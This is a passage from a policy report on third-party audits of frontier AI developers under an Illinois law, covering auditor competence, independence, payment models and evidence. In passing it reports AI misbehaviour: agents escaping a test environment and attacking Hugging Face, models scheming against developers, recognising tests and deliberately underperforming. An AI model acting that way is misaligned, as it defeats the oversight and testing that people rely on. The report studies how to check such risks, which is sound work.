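An auditor needs expertise in information security both to judge how the developer protects its models and to protect whatever the auditor receives. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do, so a tester who can't contain the model may cause the harm that the test was meant to prevent.

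The mix depends on what the auditor has to decide:

| Question in the audit | Competence that matters most | What else the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Did every new model have a test before release? | Audit method | Someone who can tell a new model from an update |
| Did the tests meet the promised conditions? | Model testing | Audit method, to trace the logs; domain knowledge, to judge the assumed attacker |
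| Were the tests good enough? | Domain knowledge and model testing | Audit method, to record the reasoning |
| Do the internal controls work? | Audit method | Someone who knows how AI companies make release decisions |
| Does the developer protect its unreleased models as it promised? | Information security | Audit method |
| Did the developer mislead the public about catastrophic risk? | Law | Domain knowledge and model testing |

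The Center for Democracy and Technology's guidelines for AI assessment in general include a longer list of necessary skills, with experts in privacy, mental health and biased outputs, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An Illinois auditor can do without most of these experts because the Act is limited to catastrophic risks. But the guidelines also recommend examining the incentives inside AI companies, which would help in assessing internal controls.

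### What outsiders already do for developers

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading developers, sorts third-party assessments into three types by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, review whether the tests measure what they are supposed to, or examine whether the results support the conclusion that a model is safe enough. The forum reports that rerunning tests often reveals scoring errors, or results that change when someone slightly rewords a prompt. In a robustness assessment, outsiders use their own methods, which may include attacking the model's safeguards. In a supplementary assessment, they lend the developer expertise and help it design tests for internal use.

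The forum's account expressly excludes assessments of regulatory compliance, so an organisation could have worked for developers for years under any of these headings without having done the job that Illinois requires, though confirmation comes closest to it. The forum represents the companies under assessment, and its view that outsiders should complement internal safety work suits them. But it acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that people who combine deep knowledge of AI with expertise in biosecurity or cybersecurity are rare.

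OpenAI's agreements with four outside organisations, announced on 16 November 2026, show how far current work is from a compliance audit:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme (covertly work against their developers), is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their controls, and whether anyone would notice.
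- METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do on their own, will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which makes this supplementation in the forum's sense.

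The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organisations but noted that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. That is the central question in an Illinois audit. The organisations may still be able to answer it, but their agreements with OpenAI don't cover it, so this work won't give them experience of doing so.

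### Comparing the candidates

#### Specialist evaluators

METR has the broadest record of the specialists. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022. According to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, METR carried out a risk assessment in 2026 involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. With Redwood Research, it also investigated how OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

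Two founders of an AI assurance company say in their Korea Times column that evaluators test models and do not attest to compliance. This is mostly true, but it understates what evaluators do. In a LessWrong post, Buck, who works at Redwood, distinguishes between generating facts, for example by testing a model, and analysing evidence that others have produced. He suspects that these need different skills and perhaps different organisations. By his classification, METR has done both, since it has also reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk of sabotage by its models. Such a review is closer to an audit than a capability test is. The evaluators seem to lack practice in checking a whole company's records against legal duties, and an established system for reviewing one another's conclusions.

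They are also small. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes a handful of groups, mostly non-profits, that are suddenly in demand. The same names keep coming up. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), for example, OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as its independent private testers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money. But Business Standard reports that METR has struggled to hire enough researchers even after raising funds, so more money may not quickly produce more auditors.

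#### Accounting firms

The large accounting firms have the staff that the evaluators lack, and long experience of auditing organisations against stated criteria. They could check dates, records and internal controls well. The column in The Korea Times argues that they can hire technical talent, and that the difficult part will be fitting those specialists into their methods. That seems right, because an accountant may know how to rely on a property valuer, but accounting has no equivalent tradition for relying on someone who measures whether a model is hiding what it can do.

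According to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, the AICPA and a company called AIUC now offer an examination of a firm's controls together with certification of its AI agents, which includes quarterly retesting. This shows that accountants can work with technical testers, but it is weaker evidence that they could judge a test of whether an AI system would help someone with biological weapons.

#### Security and management-system assessors

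Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that also sells accredited AI assurance. Firms like hers can judge whether a developer protects its models from theft and whether it has management processes and follows them. She argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system. Her firm would gain from stricter entry requirements, but her argument also limits what her own profession can claim to assess.

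These assessors may confirm that a management process exists without judging whether it is any good. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that a company could satisfy some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 with very little effort or an enormous amount. An assessor used to such criteria may record that a developer has a procedure for biology tests but not examine its quality.

Counting AI assurance firms overstates capacity. Groves and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 companies in the United Kingdom offer AI assurance goods or services, and that about 80 of them specialise in it. But much of the established work concerns narrower systems, such as hiring software. One practitioner said that the methods for evaluating autonomous AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models.

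#### Academic groups

Academics can supply expertise in a risk domain and are used to criticising methods. Some also have practical experience. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's research centre on existential risk, told Krywko that he had audited around 30 AI companies. But a university group may find it harder to provide a full team on a fixed date every year, or to store a developer's secrets securely.

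Chiodo argues that an audit team must include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a team can't audit a role it doesn't understand. Taken literally, this is too strict for Illinois, since an auditor of catastrophic risk doesn't need an expert in chat window design. But it's a good rule for the roles on which the framework depends. If nobody on the audit team can read a model's training records, the team has to take the developer's word that testers used a version without safety training.

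#### Mixed teams

Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic has chosen Accenture, a large consultancy, as its first embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company, and that Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Using a large consultancy solves the problem of size better than any non-profit could, though the two companies also have a joint business group. A mixed team can also come from several organisations, for example when an accounting firm contracts an evaluator.

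Government institutes could be useful partners for third-party auditors, though they are not third-party auditors themselves. OpenAI has worked with the American and British AI safety institutes. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may lack the data or expertise for testing in classified areas. A government institute could, for example, judge a test of whether a model can help with nuclear weapons and give the auditor its conclusion without the secrets behind it. The auditor would then have to disclose how much of the report rests on work it could not check.

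### One plausible team

Suppose that the developer in the running example released twelve models during the year and promised to test each for help with biological weapons, for cyberattack skills and for signs of escaping control. A team of nine could do a reasonable first audit, with about five of them working on it full time:

- a lead auditor with experience of compliance audits, who signs the report
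- two audit staff, who check the list of models, trace records and interview employees
- two specialists in model testing, one of whom knows the research on loss of control
- a biologist with laboratory experience
- a security specialist, who examines both the protection of the models and the cyberattack tests
- a lawyer
- an experienced reviewer who takes no part in the fieldwork and challenges the draft

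The main difficulty is getting these people to work on the same question. Say the audit staff find no test record for the twelfth model, and an engineer explains that it was only an update. A testing specialist recalculates the training computation and finds that it exceeded the developer's threshold for a new test. The lawyer confirms that this threshold was in force on the release date. The biologist judges whether the new training could plausibly have added dangerous knowledge, which helps the lead auditor decide whether the deviation is material. If any of them misunderstands the others, the report will be wrong even though each is competent in their own field. Groves and colleagues therefore treat translation between disciplines as a separate competence.

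A team of nine can't retest twelve models from scratch. For comparison, Apollo Research is assigning six people for four months to one family of risks at one company. The team of nine would have to rely on the developer's own tests for most models and rerun only a few, ideally where a result was close to the danger threshold or looked odd.

The lead should probably come from an audit background, since the signature covers compliance and internal controls. Such a person may overrule specialists without understanding them, but letting the specialists take disagreements directly to the reviewer would reduce that risk. A specialist evaluator could also lead the audit if it hired someone experienced to run the compliance work.

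### Track records in a new field

California has taken a different approach from Illinois. In September 2026 its governor signed a law under which the state will designate private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to assess AI. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association whose members include OpenAI and EY, had opposed the bill in a letter of 25 August, partly because of how applicants' competence would be judged. The bill required a state agency to consider whether an applicant could assess AI risks, employed people with enough technical expertise and could manage conflicts of interest, but it did not require a minimum level of experience, a record of comparable work, accreditation under a recognised scheme or independently validated methods. The association warned that the state might lend its authority to organisations of very uneven quality.

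This is a fair description of the bill as it stood then. It is less reliable as a prediction of who will get a designation, because the agency still has to write the detailed requirements and can add whatever the bill left out. Some of the association's four conditions would also be difficult for anyone to meet, which is the harder problem.

The agency can set a minimum level of experience if it counts only relevant work. A firm that has done a hundred bias audits of hiring software may know nothing about biological weapons, so an evaluator with five projects in that area would be a much better choice for assessing that risk.

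Almost no auditor could show a record of comparable work if "comparable" means an audit of a frontier developer's compliance with a catastrophic-risk law, because Illinois won't require the first such audits until 2028. Requiring that record would exclude nearly everyone at first and later protect the firms that got in early. The agency could instead ask for a record in each part of the work: compliance audits in another hazardous industry, published model tests, or a review of a developer's safety argument. A team could then qualify through its members' combined records.

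Accreditation already exists for bodies that certify AI management systems, but it doesn't show that they can judge a biology test of an AI model. Requiring validated methods is reasonable for record checks and sampling, which auditors in other fields have used for decades, but premature for many model tests. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluations, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively.

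An applicant without a track record could still demonstrate its competence. The agency could give every applicant the same invented case file with planted faults, such as a model missing from the list, a test run on the wrong version and a danger threshold raised after the results were seen. It could then compare what each team found and how many false alarms it raised. This would be an imperfect test, since real developers don't hand over tidy files, but it would measure competence more directly than years in business do. The Business Software Alliance is right that a state designation should rest on objective and consistent requirements, but a long track record is only one way to meet that standard and isn't yet practical in this field.

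### Qualifications for individuals

Several organisations are trying to turn AI auditing into a profession with its own qualifications. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors, a body of practitioners, aims to organise the field and promote standards for it. BABL AI and ForHumanity train and certify AI auditors under their own programmes, according to Groves and colleagues. The International Association of Privacy Professionals offers a course and a certificate in AI governance.

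Nearly all the people interviewed for the study thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. They disagreed about who should provide it, and some doubted it would make audits much better. Each certifying body writes its own programme, so two certified auditors may have learned quite different things. Illinois doesn't require any of these certificates, and holding one would not by itself satisfy the competence clause.

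Groves and colleagues recommend certification in modular tracks, so that people can show the expertise relevant to a particular kind of work. Auditors of catastrophic risk might all take a course in audit method, and then some would specialise in biology, cybersecurity or loss of control. This would suit mixed teams, because a client could see which member was qualified for which question. However, each track would need frequent revision. For example, a course on model testing would already be out of date if it was written before researchers noticed that models react to the tester's identity.

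### Signs of an unqualified auditor

Until dependable qualifications exist, clients and regulators have to judge firms from their proposals and reports. Several things should worry them:

- The firm offers to conclude that a model is "safe" without asking what the criteria are.
- It can't name the person who will judge the biology tests, or it names a well-known expert who will spend only a few hours on the work.
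- Its checklist is the same one it uses for hiring software.
- It treats a written procedure as proof that employees follow it.
- It accepts the developer's list of models without comparing it with anything else.
- Nobody on the team can explain how a dangerous model might pass a test, for example because the testers made too little effort or the model recognised the situation.
- It has no plan for containing a model with lowered safeguards or for storing confidential documents.
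- It presents an entry on a register, or a general certificate in AI governance, as evidence that it can do this particular audit.
- Its draft report does not state what the team left out, or nobody outside the team will review it.

A developer can check most of these points before it signs a contract. The Illinois Attorney General will usually have to wait for the report. The report must list the personnel and describe the methods, but it doesn't have to give anyone's qualifications, so an official may have to ask whether the person who judged the biology tests was a biologist.

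## Keeping the auditor independent of the audited company

A competent auditor can still favour the company it audits if it hopes to keep the client. In the running example, the developer has no test record for the twelfth of its models, and the auditor must decide whether that is a "material deviation". The auditor has little room for leniency about whether the record is missing, but plenty in deciding whether the gap is material. An outsider usually can't tell whether a lenient judgement reflects bias or ordinary disagreement among competent people. Independence therefore matters most for the determinations that TechNet called highly subjective.

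### How a developer can influence its auditor

A developer can most obviously influence its auditor through the appointment. In Illinois the developer will choose and pay its auditor every year, so if it dislikes one report it can hire another auditor for the next. The auditor knows this, so the developer doesn't have to threaten it. Venkatasubramanian, the Brown University computer scientist, asked in an interview with CNBC (2026) whether an auditor would stop getting business after an unfavourable report. The small number of developers makes this problem worse. Six companies signed the White House commitment, and probably not many more meet the Illinois thresholds. An auditor with 200 clients paying equal fees loses 0.5% of its income when one leaves, compared with 20% for an auditor with five, whose other four clients may also have read the report that made the fifth leave.

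A developer can also do other business with its auditor. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. An auditor in this position can lose much more than the audit fee if it upsets the client. The lost business would be harder to replace than in most industries, because only a few companies make the leading models that a consultancy's customers want.

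Job offers influence individual auditors more than audit firms. Someone who can judge tests of whether an AI model helps people make biological weapons has few possible employers, and the audited companies can usually pay the most. An auditor who hopes to join one of these companies next year has a reason to be agreeable. People also move from the companies to audit firms, and may then have to judge the work of former colleagues.

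Access matters most to specialist evaluators, because only the developer can provide an unreleased model. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. The Illinois Act reduces that power by giving the auditor a right to the materials it needs. But an evaluator that also wants early access to models for its own research would still depend on the developer's goodwill.

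Finally, a developer can control what the auditor publishes. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic is now setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first conduct narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge them publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and only METR has it. An evaluator with only a handful of developers to audit can't easily build a reputation elsewhere if one of them blocks its report.

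Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings, which closes much of this channel for METR. But the tiers also create a new incentive to please the company. SecureBio is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after that review. SecureBio knows that Anthropic will make this decision, even though the company may well base it on the quality of the work.

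### What evaluators accept from developers

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. According to CNBC, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024, and it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face incident. METR could therefore offend a developer without losing funding. However, it does accept significant free use of developers' models. In a disclosure quoted by NPR, METR says that this benefit and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

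Donations can introduce a different bias. People who already worry about AI are more likely to fund an organisation that studies its dangers, so a donor-funded auditor might feel some pressure to find dangers. Donors can also lose interest, which is a problem when the law requires an audit every year.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should be paid fairly and takes larger, established industries as the model for evaluation. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, but says in a blog post quoted by CNBC that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

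People at an AI company can also own equity in an auditor. Fortune (2025) reported that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, was an early investor in AIUC, which combines insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, had been Anthropic's first product hire. AIUC mainly serves businesses that use agents, and nobody has proposed it as Anthropic's Illinois auditor, but its ownership is a good test of how far the states' rules reach.

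### What Illinois and California prohibit

Illinois has two short prohibitions and a duty to disclose. California's auditor registration law, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, has a longer list.

| Channel | Illinois Act | California's AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial interests | Neither party may have one in the other | No financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence |
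| Fees tied to results | Prohibited | No express ban, but the general rule on ties probably covers them |
| Other services | Not mentioned | Allowed unless the general rule on ties applies |
| Review of one's own work | Not mentioned | Prohibited |
| Former staff of the audited company | Auditor must disclose conflicts | 12-month bar for those with a material role in the subject of the audit |
| Future jobs with the audited company | Auditor must disclose conflicts | No seeking, negotiating or accepting a job during the audit |
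| Choice and reappointment of the auditor | Left to the developer | Left to the audited company |
| Publication | Developer publishes its own summary and a redacted report | Auditor gives the report to the audited company, which need not publish it |

The Illinois General Assembly did not define "financial interest". If the term covers only shares and loans, an auditor could earn large sums from a joint business with the developer and still qualify. If it covers every commercial relationship, hardly any large consultancy would qualify. The clause also sets no minimum, so read literally, it would bar an accounting firm that owned a few Alphabet shares from auditing Google. It applies to "the large frontier developer", not to its founders or staff, so Mann's personal stake might not stop AIUC from auditing Anthropic. California's test would at least require AIUC to ask whether that stake could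 reasonably be expected to impair its judgement.

Illinois also lets auditors review work they helped produce. A specialist could help a developer design its biology tests in spring and then judge in autumn whether those tests satisfy the framework. The report would have to disclose the conflict, but the Act wouldn't prevent the audit. California would prohibit it if the specialist's contribution was material. California's rule is better, though in such a small field it could exclude the people best able to judge a test, since they may have helped to write it.

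California's 12-month staffing rule would not by itself stop someone from auditing their own work. A researcher who ran a developer's biology tests until February 2028 could join an audit in March 2029 that covers all of 2028, including her last weeks at the developer. The self-review rule might exclude her, but its wording concerns work by the audit firm, so it's unclear whether it also covers work the firm's staff did in earlier jobs.

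The law does even less to stop the prospect of a job at the audited company from influencing an auditor. An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wanted tighter restrictions on such moves. The enacted law omits the 12-month ban, so an auditor can apply for a job with the company within days of signing the report.

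Licensed accountants in California satisfy these rules automatically if they follow their profession's standards, including the AICPA's code of conduct. The state agency may add standards for other auditors, and could use that power to ban result-tied fees expressly. That power probably doesn't extend to Illinois audits, because AB 1405 applies to audits of controls necessary for compliance with "state law", which most naturally means California's. According to a briefing on Mondaq, the independent verification organisations that California designates will also have to report funding sources relevant to their independence, though reporting these sources doesn't change who pays.

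### Staff who talk to outsiders

Neither state's audit provisions give the auditor a right to interview a developer's employees privately. This is a serious omission, because an engineer may know that the testers used the wrong version of a model even if no document records it. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in early October 2026 shows how contentious such contact can become.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Tomek Korbak, one of the three, was METR's technical contact during its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni also worked on OpenAI's side of that investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. The scope of METR's work had caused friction. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's vice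 president of research and safety wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak complained internally that METR wouldn't get enough access.

On 1 September, The Information published an article about a secret technique in OpenAI's Astra model, and OpenAI began to look for the leak. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing Signal messages to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher METR had contracted for the Hugging Face inquiry. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three.

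OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. In the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company insists the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it told The Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not disclosed what information it says they mishandled.

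The researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company, and say they never received a written explanation. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says the company had authorised him to discuss with Greenblatt a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets first. Wang says the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, and that she had asked the company to remove that access. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

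The public evidence doesn't show which account is right. A company may dismiss people who leak its secrets, and an auditor's need for candour doesn't entitle staff to send anything they like through any app. But the effect on the remaining staff matters to an auditor whatever the motive was. Korbak and Balesni both report that former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. Wang worries that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. These reports come from people in a dispute with the company, so they are weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or greatly reducing outside auditors' access. OpenAI responded in October that it was finalising contracts with outside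 safety assessors and remained committed to embedding them, according to CNBC.

According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three also asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI told its staff that it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. An audit contract could turn this request into a workable rule by naming the approved channels, letting the auditor choose whom to interview without a manager present, and forbidding the company to punish anyone for what they say in those interviews. METR asked developers for private staff interviews in October.

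### When the client pays for the judgement

In most financial audits, as in the model Illinois has adopted, the client chooses and pays the auditor. Many of these audits are sound. The best-known failure is Arthur Andersen's audit of Enron, an American energy company. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for other services, so Andersen would have put both fees at risk by objecting to the accounts. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of misleading accounts that Andersen had approved.

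Scholl points out in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that clients abandoned Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after the Enron scandal, which is how reputation is supposed to discipline auditors. But Scholl thinks governments have since avoided destroying another large accounting firm because so few are left. The accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of just $745,000. Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bans auditors of listed companies from selling them many other services and makes the lead partner rotate after five years. Illinois adopted neither rule for AI audits.

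Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because they judge the probability of something that hasn't happened yet. Before 2008, banks paid them to rate bundles of loans. According to Scholl, if an agency employee doubted that a bundle deserved the top rating, the bank went to a more compliant competitor. The agencies were officially recognised, but a strict agency would have lost business at once, whereas the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Their liability for bad ratings was also limited. Mortgage defaults eventually exposed the bad ratings, but a lenient judgement about the risk of an AI catastrophe could stay undetected for longer, possibly until the catastrophe happened.

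Neither case proves that client payment caused the failure. Enron deceived many people besides its auditor, and investors who paid for their own research also misjudged American housing. To isolate the effect of payment, someone would have to change how auditors are appointed and paid at some companies but not others.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a new system for environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required many industrial plants to have their pollution audited, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In a two-year experiment covering 473 plants, the researchers randomly assigned 233 to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

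The new system made several changes at once. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants, which is known as back-checking. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot in the air), but the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors had reported many readings just below the limit. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants the researchers had assigned them to, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from better auditors.

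Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

This is the best evidence that the way auditors are appointed and paid can determine what they report. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the plants got all of them together. A state that adopted central payment without the back-checks might benefit much less.

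### What would transfer to AI

A second team could recheck the factual parts of an AI safety audit, such as the list of models, the test dates and the promised conditions, much as it could recheck pollution readings. A false entry would be just as embarrassing as a false reading. The team could also rerun a biology test if the developer had kept the exact version of the model and the original settings, although results can vary between runs.

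Judgements are harder to check with a second audit, because two unbiased auditors can disagree about whether a test was good enough. The researchers in Gujarat could look for a pattern across hundreds of plants, but with half a dozen developers and one report each a year, it could take decades to show that auditors chosen by their clients were more lenient. Better evidence might come from giving the same anonymised file to several auditors and telling only some of them that the developer was their client.

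Enforcement is different too. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on bad readings. In Illinois, the Attorney General gets a redacted report and has to prove a violation. An honest auditor would still be useful there, but might change developers' behaviour less.

### Would competing auditors race to be lenient?

Scholl mainly criticises a proposal under which a government sets safety outcomes and licenses independent verification organisations, which then compete for developers' business. Scholl argues that these verifiers will enforce only the minimum and compete on speed and cost, because a developer has no reason to pay for more than the minimum. In other markets, customers often correct this problem. Someone who buys a building, for example, wants strict fire inspections because they could be caught in a fire. But some buyers of AI may prefer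 a lenient verifier, because other people would bear much of the harm from a catastrophe.

LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also summarises the case for licensed private verifiers: legislators understand frontier AI less well than developers do, fixed rules soon become outdated, and private verifiers are closer to the technology and should improve their methods as they compete. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a non-profit that drafts such legislation, agrees that evaluators could become dependent on developers' money. He told CNBC that without government oversight they would have an incentive to "start rubber-stamping stuff". Licensing could weaken that incentive, because a verifier would have to worry about losing its licence as well as losing clients.

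This reply works only if someone notices the leniency in time. The rating agencies had official recognition, and Gujarat's auditors needed the regulator's approval, yet both groups kept pleasing their clients. Scholl probably goes too far in saying that competition will always favour speed and cost, since Anthropic chose to let METR publish without its approval. But a rule also has to work for the least scrupulous developer, which could choose the most lenient verifier on the list.

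### Other ways to appoint and pay auditors

A public body could assign the auditors, which would remove the developer's main source of influence. This is the remedy closest to the Gujarat experiment. Scholl objects that random assignment would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods. The public body could partly solve this by giving more work to auditors whose findings are confirmed by back-checks, so that they would compete on accuracy. The shortage of auditors is a bigger obstacle. If only ten organisations are competent and seven of them have ties to a given developer, only three can be assigned to it. Some recent proposals would instead create a single independent testing body, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). This would stop developers from shopping around for an auditor, but the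 body would have no competitors trying to find its mistakes.

Fees could be pooled, with each developer paying a levy in proportion to its revenue into a fund that pays the auditors. This would work well if auditors were assigned to developers, but it would achieve little alone, because an auditor chosen by the developer would still want to be chosen again.

If auditors rotate, with each serving a single three-year term that the developer can't end early, an auditor can't lose the contract or a reappointment by writing a harsh report. The next auditor might also find what the first one missed. However, a new team needs months to learn how a developer works, and in a market of six clients the outgoing auditor will soon want work from one of the others. It would be easier to rotate the individuals on the team, as American financial auditors do with lead partners.

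Embedding assessors in a company mainly improves their access rather than their independence. Six METR employees now have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems, so they can see far more than an auditor who visits once a year. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. But those examiners work for a public authority and have legal powers, whereas METR is there by agreement. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that banks get larger teams with rotating staff, and that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Embedded staff may also grow fond of the people they work beside. METR's outside funding and publication rights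 offset some of this, but an embedded team paid by the developer would need much stronger safeguards. California may go further, since its governor has asked for advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies.

LawAI prefers mandatory liability insurance. An insurer that must pay for the harm loses money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a reason to want an accurate audit. The insurer could also hire the auditor, who would then have a client that wants to know about problems. In a separate post, LawAI compares this with fire insurance, where a company that insures the whole street has reason to care about the danger to neighbours that a homeowner ignores.

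Insurers have so far been reluctant to take on this role. Tech Policy Press cites a report that AIG and other large insurers had asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurers can't see which models their clients use or whether clients have the controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify clients' security. A mandatory audit could provide some of the missing information, but insurers may not want all of it. An insurer that discovers a weakness and fails to act on it may face claims itself, according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*.

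Catastrophic risks are also the hardest to insure. A policy with a limit of $1 billion gives the insurer no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $200 billion one. And an insurer can collect premiums for years before a rare disaster shows that it charged too little. AIG risked its own capital on mortgage-linked securities before 2008, but it misjudged them as badly as the rating agencies had and needed a government rescue. Insurance looks more promising for harms that are common enough to price, such as fraud or data loss caused by AI agents, than for the catastrophic risks that the Illinois Act covers.

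## Obtaining evidence and wording an opinion that it supports

In the running example, the developer claims that it tested before release whether each new model could help with biological weapons. An auditor who has read only the developer's published reports can write that the reports describe such tests. The auditor needs records to write that the tests took place. The auditor also needs a way to find models missing from the developer's list before writing that the developer tested every model.

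### What each kind of evidence can establish

Published documents, such as frameworks and transparency reports, establish what the developer told the public and when. They are enough to check whether the developer met a publication deadline, but they are weak evidence of what happened inside the company. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) cites research which found that TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

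Test results show how one version of a model behaved under one set of conditions. The auditor needs the raw outputs and settings as well as the score, since a developer could report the best of several runs. Rerunning a sample of the tests can expose that, but it can't show whether the tests were hard enough.

Auditors with access to the model can run their own tests. With black-box access, they send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access adds a full one. Auditors also need a version without safeguards to assess how bad the consequences could be if the safeguards failed. A test can show that a dangerous ability exists, but it may miss one because the testers made too little effort or the model deliberately underperformed.

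Internal records usually matter most for questions of compliance. They include test logs, release checklists, minutes, incident reports and records of computing use. Staff can backdate or omit a record, so auditors compare one set with another. Computing records are useful for this because training a large model takes a lot of computing, so they can reveal a model that nobody listed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that accounting for computing use is technically difficult and that less intensive audits will probably have to take the developer's figures on trust. Accountants often ask a client's bank to confirm a balance, and an AI auditor could similarly ask a cloud provider how much computing the developer bought.

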